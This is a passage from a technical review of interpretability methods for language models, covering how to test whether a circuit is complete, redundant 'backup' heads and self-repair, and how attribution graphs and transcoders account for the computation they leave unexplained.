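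For the claim about debt, the replacement comes from another applicant with the same level of debt, and the component's contribution to the decision doesn't change. For the claim about income, the replacement comes from an applicant with the same level of income, whose debt may differ, so some decisions change and the claim fails. The same procedure can also reveal an omitted part. If the explanation includes only the debt component, the missed-payments component receives activity from random applicants, and agreement with the full model falls to 82 per cent, as in the earlier example.

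Wang and colleagues used a narrower version of this idea to check the heads that detect a repeated name. They suspected that these heads passed on the position of the name's first occurrence rather than the name itself. Patching in activity from sentences with a different position reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the next group of heads in the circuit did. When they changed the names but kept the position, the effect was less than 8 per cent as large. This is good evidence that the heads pass on the position.

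Gao and Gao ran a similar check on what the model stores about each example. Replacing one example sentence with another on the same topic changed the margin by only 0.08, while replacing it with a sentence from the other category lowered the margin by 2.87. The example's exact wording therefore had very little effect on the answer, as their explanation predicts.

A vague explanation can pass causal scrubbing too easily. If a researcher claims only that the debt component passes on everything in the application, the replacement has to come from an identical application, so it changes nothing. The test is informative only when the stated roles are specific enough that replacements can come from inputs that differ in other ways.

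## Why redundant causes go undetected

A circuit can match the full model's output and still omit some of the causes of that output, mainly because one part of a model can often do another's job. Removing either part alone then changes nothing, just as removing either high debt or missed payments changes nothing for the loan applicant who has both.

### AND, OR and additive gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways in which earlier parts of a model can drive a later one. In an AND gate, the later part responds only if all the earlier ones are active. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough. In an additive gate, each earlier part contributes its own amount. Their toy model contains one of each:

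B1 = A1 AND A2

B2 = A3 OR A4

output = B1 + B2

Each part is 1 when on and 0 when off, so the output is 2 when A1 to A4 are all on. A faithful circuit should output 2 by itself, and removing a complete circuit should reduce the output to 0.

| Proposed circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 |

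The circuit {A1, A2, A3} is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing the circuit from the model leaves A4, which keeps B2 on, so half of the output remains. The stricter test from Wang and colleagues, which removes the same components from the circuit and the model, also shows that A4 is missing. Without A3, the circuit's output falls to 1 while the model's stays at 2.

The circuit {A1, A3, A4} has the opposite fault. Removing it leaves only A2, which can't turn on B1 by itself, so the output is 0 and the circuit passes the removal test. But the circuit alone outputs 1 because it lacks A2.

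Chen and her co-authors prove that this pattern is general. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and additive gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test contains every input to the OR and additive gates but only one input to each AND gate. Researchers usually look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output, so they tend to leave out redundant causes.

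### Corrupting and restoring

A researcher can test a part of a model by corrupting or restoring its activity. To corrupt it, or "noise" it, the researcher runs the model on the original input and replaces the part's activity with its activity on a corrupted input. To restore it, or "denoise" it, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and gives the part the activity it had on the original. In the toy model, the corrupted input turns everything off.

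| Part tested | Corrupting it in the intact model | Restoring it in the corrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 (AND) | 2 falls to 1 | 0 stays at 0 |
| A3 or A4 (OR) | 2 stays at 2 | 0 rises to 1 |
| B1 or B2 (additive) | 2 falls to 1 | 0 rises to 1 |

Corrupting therefore finds AND causes and additive causes, while restoring finds OR causes and additive causes. According to Chen and colleagues, most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on corrupting alone.

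How badly this affects a method depends on how it searches. ACDC tests connections one by one and permanently removes any that barely affect the output. It therefore removes whichever of A3 and A4 it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, also retains one of the two, depending on its random starting values. EAP uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others remain active, so it misses both. Chen and her co-authors confirmed these outcomes in a tiny transformer whose OR gate was 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of two inputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When both inputs are on, x is 2 and the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero.

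Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for the disagreement between the two interventions:

effect found by corrupting = effect found by restoring + interaction

interaction = f(part and rest on) − f(part only) − f(rest only) + f(both off)

For one of two inputs to an OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the effect that restoring the input would reveal. The interaction is +1 for an AND gate and 0 for an additive gate.

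In real models, the size of the interaction also depends on the corrupted input, so whether two heads look redundant depends partly on which input the researcher chooses. When Vaidyanathan and his co-authors swapped the two names in the indirect-object task, corrupting and restoring ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. When they used unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

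The problem can also escape notice when researchers evaluate their search methods. They often test them on small transformers compiled from programs, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any part or input. A search method could do well on those programs and still miss redundant causes in a trained language model.

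### Using both interventions

Chen and colleagues run both interventions, corrupting and restoring, and classify each connection by which one reveals it. A connection found only by corrupting belongs to an AND gate, one found only by restoring belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both is additive. To build a single circuit, they modify each search method to use both effects. Their version of ACDC, for example, uses the sum of the two effects to determine whether to keep a connection.

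Tests of the approach used GPT-2 small and three tasks: the indirect-object task, choosing a plausible end year for a war, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by corrupting, as expected if the combined circuit omits fewer causes. EAP improved the most, which is consistent with its failure to find any OR connections by corrupting.

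For ACDC and EdgePruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by corrupting. Chen and her co-authors concede that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing methods. But measuring faithfulness would not reveal such an advantage, because adding A4 to {A1, A2, A3} leaves the circuit's output at 2.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. The researchers generated 30 circuits per method with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair differed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, using both interventions reduced the average difference by about 90 connections with EdgePruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP. One would expect this if the original methods chose arbitrarily between redundant connections. For EdgePruning, however, the combined result was an average of two separately learned sets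 of scores, and averaging alone reduces random variation. The average of two corrupting runs would have been a fairer baseline.

The proportions of the three gates depended heavily on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also found few AND connections, so most of its circuit was additive. The additive gates had the largest effect on the output for all three methods. These proportions don't measure how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

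The roles of the connected heads are better evidence that the gates correspond to something real. In the circuit that ACDC found for the indirect-object task, AND gates mostly combined heads with different roles, while OR gates mostly combined heads with the same role. For instance, several induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, fed the same later head through an OR gate.

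### What the gates assume

Real components produce lists of numbers, so a researcher who treats them as gates has to decide how small a change counts as no change. Chen and her co-authors also assume that the receiving part connects directly to the output, because gates in between could hide its effect. The sorting works only if both searches are equally selective. If the corrupting search keeps many more connections than the restoring search, some additive connections will appear only in the first and look like AND connections. The researchers therefore gave both circuits the same number of connections, which kept such errors acceptably low in their tests.

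They checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For additive gates, removing the second added substantially to the damage. These results fit the labels on average, but they don't show that every interaction is one of the three types.

Sorting interactions by which interventions detect their inputs fails in some cases. Suppose a part responds when at least two of its three inputs are active. Corrupting one input leaves the other two active, so the part still responds. Restoring one input when all three are corrupted isn't enough to activate it. Both interventions therefore miss all three causes. With the rule a + b − 2ab, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, both interventions detect both inputs. The gate would therefore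 be classified as additive, although its interaction term has a coefficient of −2.

Chen and her co-authors say that any circuit can be represented as a combination of their gates. "Any two of three", for example, can be written as an OR of three ANDs, but a network may compute it in a single step, with no separate AND parts for a researcher to ablate. Testing combinations of parts directly would solve the problem, but the attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

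### Backup heads

The best-documented redundancy in a language model involves the three "name mover" heads in the indirect-object circuit, which copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The eight known backup heads had compensated, with their combined direct contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68.

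To find such backups without testing every combination, Gong and his co-authors ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads:

backup score = effect after removing the primary heads − effect in the intact model

In Chen's toy model, with A3 as the primary part, A4 scores 1 − 0 = 1. A1 scores 1 − 1 = 0 because it matters equally whether or not A3 is removed, and an irrelevant part scores 0 − 0 = 0. The subtraction is needed to distinguish A4 from A1, because they would score the same if measured only after A3 is removed.

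In GPT-2 small, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that measured heads only in the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, reduced the score's figure to about 40 per cent, so the score was not simply detecting heads that respond to any disruption.

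Gong and his co-authors then added the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without backups. This reduced the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses to losing the name movers from 0.47 logits to 0.24. The originally documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced the gap to 0.18, but ablating those heads did much more damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the researcher has found the right backups.

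The method needs a known set of primary heads to start from. The evidence for it is also weaker beyond this circuit. In eight other models, adding the highest-scoring induction heads completed circuits better than adding random heads, but in only five did it work better than adding the model's next strongest induction heads. Across twelve tests involving several kinds of head, the score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12.

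### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one layer of attention heads with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, reduced it less. For the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits.

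Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backups because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But Chinchilla 7B also has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for them.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

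Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backups. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the output. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. Rescaling does not explain the backups in GPT-2 small, however. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisor fixed, their method identified those backups even more accurately.

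### Backups that are already active

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from interactions already at work in the intact model. They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from those neurons gradually, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through a neutral value (0) to the signal for the opposite answer (−1). The contribution of a later part followed a straight line:

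contribution = own + γλ

Suppose "own" is 0.8 and γ is −0.3. The part contributes 0.5 in the intact model, 0.8 when the signal is neutral and 1.1 when the signal is reversed. Its contribution changes with every change in the signal, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on would stay constant and then jump. An experimenter who compared only the first and last values might mistake the part for such a backup.

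Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9 per cent of each part's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The main experiment covered only one task and parts chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so it doesn't rule out real switches elsewhere.

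Layers also counteract each other in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one added. The reversal grows when the researchers amplify the earlier layer's output and shrinks when they reduce it. An ablation can therefore remove both a contribution and some of the reversal it would have triggered. This pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, which does not show it.

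Self-repair may be less effective in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that supply the right name in six Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data. They compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, made up for the entire loss. The largest, with 12 billion, failed to recover about 0.38 logits.

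Much of the repair in the smallest model came from heads that normally reduce the right name's lead. In the intact model, those heads reduced it by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, so the lead could recover more when their effect weakened. The largest model still had backup heads, though. In a second experiment on that model, the right name's lead fell by 0.58 logits after the ablation, and by 0.88 when the researchers also kept 34 heads from adjusting in response. A model can therefore show little overall repair and still contain many redundant parts.

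### Does a silent backup count as a cause?

One could object that a backup that was inactive when the model gave its answer did not help cause that answer, so an explanation can omit it and still be complete. McGrath and colleagues raise a version of this issue when they ask whether responsibility lies with the original layer or with the parts that compensate for its loss. They suggest drawing on computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on "actual causality", the study of what caused a particular event.

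Philosophers distinguish overdetermination from preemption, but an ordinary ablation gives the same result for both. In overdetermination, two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. In preemption, the first stone breaks the window and the second flies through the empty frame. In both cases, the window would still have broken if either stone had been removed, but only in overdetermination did both stones help break it.

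The bank's model is a case of overdetermination, because both components are active for an applicant with high debt and missed payments. The explanation "Your debt is high" omits the missed payments, which also caused the refusal. If the bank redesigned the model to check for missed payments only when the debt component had not refused the applicant, it would be a case of preemption. "Your debt is high" would then name the only active component, but an applicant who paid off the debt would still be refused because of the missed payments.

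Halpern's 2016 definition of a cause distinguishes the two cases by holding other parts of the model at the values they actually had. In the redesigned model, the missed-payments component was inactive. If it is held inactive while the debt component is removed, the result is approval, so the debt component caused the refusal. In the original model, the missed-payments component was active, so holding it active preserves the refusal when the debt component is removed. Neither component passes the test alone, and under the definition, the two together are the cause.

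Researchers already test for redundant causes by freezing backup heads at their normal outputs. In the smallest Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues ablated heads that had directly contributed 0.80 logits, and the correct name's lead rose slightly. When they also froze the backup heads and the heads that suppress the name, the lead fell by 0.73 logits. The ablated heads were clearly causes of the answer, even though removing them had seemed harmless.

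Under the objection, a complete explanation lists the causes that acted on this input, so it can omit a fully silent backup but not an overdetermining cause. Under the removal test and the stricter test from Wang and colleagues, it lists everything that could sustain the behaviour, including parts that act only after damage. By the first definition, the removal test can wrongly mark an explanation as incomplete, because the behaviour may survive through a part that played no role in the original answer. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour still needs the longer list, because a backup could sustain it.

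Restoring also fails to find a fully silent backup, because it only copies the backup's silent state into the corrupted run. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single parts of the intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant part.

The known backups in GPT-2 small, however, directly contribute 0.57 logits to the right name's lead even before the name movers are ablated, so a circuit without them is incomplete by either standard. Their contribution of 1.68 logits after the ablation measures what they can do when the name movers are gone, and using it to describe their part in the original answer would overstate that part about threefold.

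## Measuring the computation an explanation leaves out

The removal test can show that a circuit omits causes of a behaviour, but not where in the model those causes lie. An attribution graph shows how a model produced one particular output, and it includes nodes for the activity that the explanation fails to account for. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe how to build one and use the method on an 18-layer research model and on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

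In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows that the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's initial letter, and these activate other features that promote "DAG". A feature is a direction of activity that a second network extracts from the model, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single concept.

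### Building an attribution graph

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks. It receives the same input as they do and predicts their output using millions of features, but training keeps nearly all of these at zero for any given token. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature helps to predict the output of one MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder, it can also contribute directly to the outputs of all later blocks.
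2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. Freeze the divisors that rescale the residual stream as well.
3. Subtract the transcoder's prediction from the real output of each MLP block at each position, and add the difference back as a fixed quantity. Each of these differences is an error node.
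4. Trace the influence. With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. A program converts the contributions to shares and multiplies the shares along every path to the output.
5. Prune the graph. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains.

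The sum over all paths in the fourth step has a compact form. If A is the table of shares for single arrows, A² gives the shares for paths of two arrows, A³ for paths of three, and so on, so the total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks with this transcoder and left out the error nodes, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original for half of their test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

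Including the error nodes makes the match exact for every prompt because of how the errors are defined, so the exact match is not evidence that the features explain anything. A transcoder whose features were always zero would match the model equally well, because the error nodes would supply the entire output of every MLP block.

### Two scores for the unexplained part

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more:

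completeness score = Σ wₜ (1 − eₜ) / Σ wₜ

Here eₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from errors, and wₜ is the node's influence on the output. The best possible score is 1, whereas lower is better for the removal test's score of the same name.

The replacement score looks at whole paths. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming arrows, so all influence starts at one or the other:

replacement score = influence from tokens / (influence from tokens + influence from errors)

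Suppose a token activates feature A, which activates feature B, which promotes the output, and that A, B and the output each get 20 per cent of their input from errors. The completeness score is 0.8. But the token supplies 80 per cent of A's input, A supplies 80 per cent of B's, and B supplies 80 per cent of the output's, so the replacement score is 0.8³, or 0.51. In a chain of ten such steps, the completeness score would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would be 0.11.

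This helps to explain the following results for transcoders with 10 million features each:

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a prompt about patent examiners and the path lengths with one about capital cities, so the columns may not be strictly comparable. Still, 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60, and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, both close to the reported replacement scores. The cross-layer transcoder's advantage seems to come mainly from shorter paths, since the errors at each step are about as large for both.

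Both scores normally count the size of each contribution and ignore its sign, so they can understate the importance of an error. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −4 to a node, and an error contributes +1. The error is one tenth of the total size, so the node counts as 90 per cent explained. But the node's total input is 2, and the error supplies half of it. If the node needs an input of at least 1.5 to become active, it would be inactive without the error, because its input would be 1.

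A transcoder can also get a lower replacement score even when it imitates the model better. In a joint report, researchers from several laboratories, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, repeated and extended the work on small public models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a per-layer transcoder for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The distance between the two sets of probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

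### From thousands of nodes to a readable diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so researchers have to prune it before they can read it. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG":

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes | Completeness score |
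|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three quarters of the graph and lowers the score by 0.17. Removing another 28 nodes lowers the score by almost as much again.

Published diagrams are even smaller than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues select parts of the graph by hand and combine similar features into groups called supernodes. They leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a prompt as an arithmetic problem, so they don't score the diagrams. Without a score, readers can't tell how much of the computation a diagram covers.

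Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report scores for one such diagram, which explains how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A handmade version with 21 features in five groups scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method placed 458 features in eight groups and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. Some of that improvement must come from including more than twenty times as many features.

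In probe prompting, a language model writes a few new sentences about the concepts in the original prompt. A program records which words each feature responds to most strongly, then uses fixed rules to sort the features into groups such as "Texas" or "say Austin". The new sentences can help correct a mistaken label. For example, one feature was most active on "is" in the original prompt, which suggested that it detected that word. In the new sentences, it was most active on whatever word came just before "capital", so it more likely helps the model produce "capital".

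To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo ran the model on the equivalent prompt for each of the other 49 states. They suppressed the features for that state, its city and its capital, amplified the corresponding features for Texas, and checked whether the answer changed to "Austin". The answer changed for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the hand-made ones. Random features never changed the answer to "Austin", and features chosen only for their influence did so for at most six states. The hand-made groups supplied only the Texas features, because nobody had labelled the other 49 graphs by hand.

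The hand-made groups did nearly as well in this test despite much lower scores. A successful swap shows that the chosen features can redirect the answer, but not that they include everything the model used to reach the original one. The method was also less reliable in other tests, succeeding for 73 per cent of all pairs of states but only 19 per cent of pairs in a task about painters, even though the researchers tried several combinations of groups for each pair and adjusted the strength of the intervention.

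### Scores for long conversations

An ordinary attribution graph has separate nodes for every token, so it becomes unmanageable for a long conversation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the model's activations over each turn and uses sparse autoencoders to extract features from the averages. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, the paper estimates that averaging reduces the graph from about 128,000 nodes to 5,000 across four layers.

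The researchers compared these features with ordinary per-token features and with a nested design, in which half of the features are trained to rebuild the turn averages and the full set is trained to rebuild individual tokens. They tested all three on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In longer conversations, completeness and replacement scores were higher, but the measured effects of altering features matched the arrows less closely.

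The researchers suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that the tokens may account for less of the influence, but they tested neither idea. A higher score for a longer conversation is therefore weak evidence that the graph explains that conversation better.

The nested features had the highest scores and the turn-averaged features the lowest. But when a language model compared pairs of feature lists, it judged the turn-averaged list to be the more complete description of a turn 88 per cent of the time. A list of features can describe a text well and still account for relatively little of how a model processed it.

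### What the errors contain

The transcoders' reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the research model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of this error to having too few features to give every concept its own. The errors can be much larger for unusual text. When they disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request. Lindsey and colleagues also found graphs for other models in which errors prevented researchers from tracing important circuits.

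An error node has no incoming arrows, although the original model computed the activity it represents from earlier activity. That activity may include rare concepts that the transcoder never learned, or combinations of familiar ones. It may also include partly formed concepts, if several layers build up a concept gradually and the transcoder detects only the finished version. Some of it may have no effect on the output, as in the tests of concept-based explanations, where most of what the concepts failed to reconstruct made little difference.

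Researchers can test whether the errors contain partly computed features by ablating the errors in earlier layers and then restoring a few later features to their normal values. If the errors mattered only because they helped to build those later features, the behaviour should return in full. Preliminary experiments on subject–verb agreement have recovered much of the lost performance, but not all of it. Even a full recovery would not settle the question, because the errors might instead contain complete features that the researchers failed to extract and that normally activate the later ones.

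### Why the model attended where it did

A graph with no errors can still leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the prompt and to a feature that is active on text following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

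The model made that choice through attention, by drawing information from option B instead of the others. The graph takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't count them as errors, so both scores could be 1. The researchers then found three features that seemed to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions confirmed that these features were important, but how they direct the model's attention is still partly a guess.

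Attention is harder to break down than an MLP block's output because it depends on pairs of features. An attention head multiplies a list of numbers from the later position (the query) by one from the earlier position (the key). If 100 features contribute to each, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions. If several heads share a task, the pairs for any one head could be misleading.

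Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to attention. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) cite one such extension, by Kamath and colleagues, but object that it doesn't identify units spread across several heads. They split a model's weights into simple pieces instead of extracting features from its activations. In a four-layer model with 67 million weights, the pieces they found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. One pair of pieces, for example, detects "it" together with a verb such as "is".

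### Features that stay inactive

An attribution graph contains only the features that were active on the prompt, but a model's answer can depend on other features being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, this suppression lets the model answer. The default graph doesn't show the suppression because the suppressed features have no nodes.

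Suppose one of these features receives +5 because the user has asked a question and −7 from the features for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −2, so it stays inactive. Without the −7, it would be active and might prevent the answer. The suppression is therefore a cause of the answer, but neither score includes it.

Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about well-known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when a researcher already has an idea of what to compare. For a more general search, they suggest ablating active features to see which inactive ones switch on.

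### Matching the output by a different route

Training rewards a transcoder for predicting the outputs of the MLP blocks, whether or not it computes them in the same way. To check whether it does, Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first.

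Some predictions were very specific. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, only the last digit of the model's answer changed, from 95 to 98. But they couldn't always explain the new digit.

Such tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers kept the attention patterns frozen during the interventions, which nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on another. Only the knock-on effects, such as the second feature's effect on a third, really test the graph. In the case studies, they also usually altered several features at once and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect.

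Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, with less favourable results. They made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model, with error terms included, and compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. The responses differed considerably more in later layers, especially in size. Transcoders with more features reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, but their responses matched the model's slightly less well.

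Features may also obscure how a model does addition. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show what amounts to a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. The features can predict the right output for each prompt while breaking up the structure that connects the prompts.

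### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

Critics of cross-layer transcoders argue that the short paths behind their high replacement scores can skip steps that the model takes. Suppose the bank rebuilds its loan model as a network with two layers. The first layer raises a risk flag if the applicant has high debt or missed payments. The second rejects any flagged applicant unless somebody has guaranteed the loan.

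A cross-layer transcoder could learn a first-layer feature for each combination of debt, missed payments and guarantee. The feature for "high debt, no missed payments, no guarantee" would write both the flag and the refusal. Together, these features would reproduce both layers exactly for every possible applicant, with no active features in the second layer. There would be no errors, so both scores would be 1. But the graph would have no path from the flag to the refusal. It would imply that removing the flag changes nothing, but without the flag the bank's network would approve everyone.

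The training method can favour this shortcut. Along with the prediction error, training minimises a penalty on active features:

penalty = λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the combined length of the vectors it writes to all layers, and λ and c are constants. Two features that each write a vector of length 1 to a different layer have a total length of 2. A single feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of those two layers has a combined length of √2, about 1.4, so the shortcut gets a smaller penalty.

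Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a language model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder shows a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. It also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and its graph doesn't show the reinforcement. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

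Defenders can reply that many of these steps are only repetition. Models often amplify a signal from layer to layer so that other signals don't drown it out, and a graph that lists the same concept seven times is harder to read but no more informative. An experiment can in principle distinguish repeated steps from steps the model needs. If blocking what one layer passes to the next destroys the later result, the model needed the intermediate step, but if the result survives, the layers were probably doing the same work in parallel.

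It is also unclear how common the problem is. The loan example has only eight possible inputs, so one feature per input is feasible, but a language model has far too many possible input texts for that. When two transcoders give different circuits for a real model, nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer version may have added steps that don't exist. Someone who only wants to predict outputs may not care which circuit is right, provided the predictions also hold for unfamiliar inputs, but anyone who wants to change the model needs to know. Possible remedies include penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately, or limiting how many layers it can write to.

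### Why a graph can't compute the output

Bushnaq and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph without the original model, and they apply it to the graphs in their own paper too. An arrow shows how much one node influenced another on one prompt, but not the rule that connects them. Similarly, the three loan rules had identical scores but gave different outputs once the applicant had paid off the debt.

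The transcoder used to build a graph can process a new prompt, but in a test by Ameisen and colleagues, it matched the research model's next token only half the time without error nodes. Error nodes make the match exact, and computing them requires running the original model on that prompt.

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by extracting pieces of the network's weights. Any selection of these pieces is a set of weights for the original network, so researchers can run the network with only that selection and measure what it leaves out. At each position in the text, their method marked an average of 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use as important. With only those pieces, the model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had about the same loss after 12 per cent of its training.

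The unimportant pieces should make no difference in any combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the combinations that did the most damage when partly or wholly removed. After 20 search steps, the distance between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so removing supposedly unimportant pieces could completely change the output. The researchers want their method to withstand longer searches, but they don't think it should withstand every possible one, because a search can exploit random interference among pieces that normally have almost no effect.

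## Whether one circuit explains all inputs of a task

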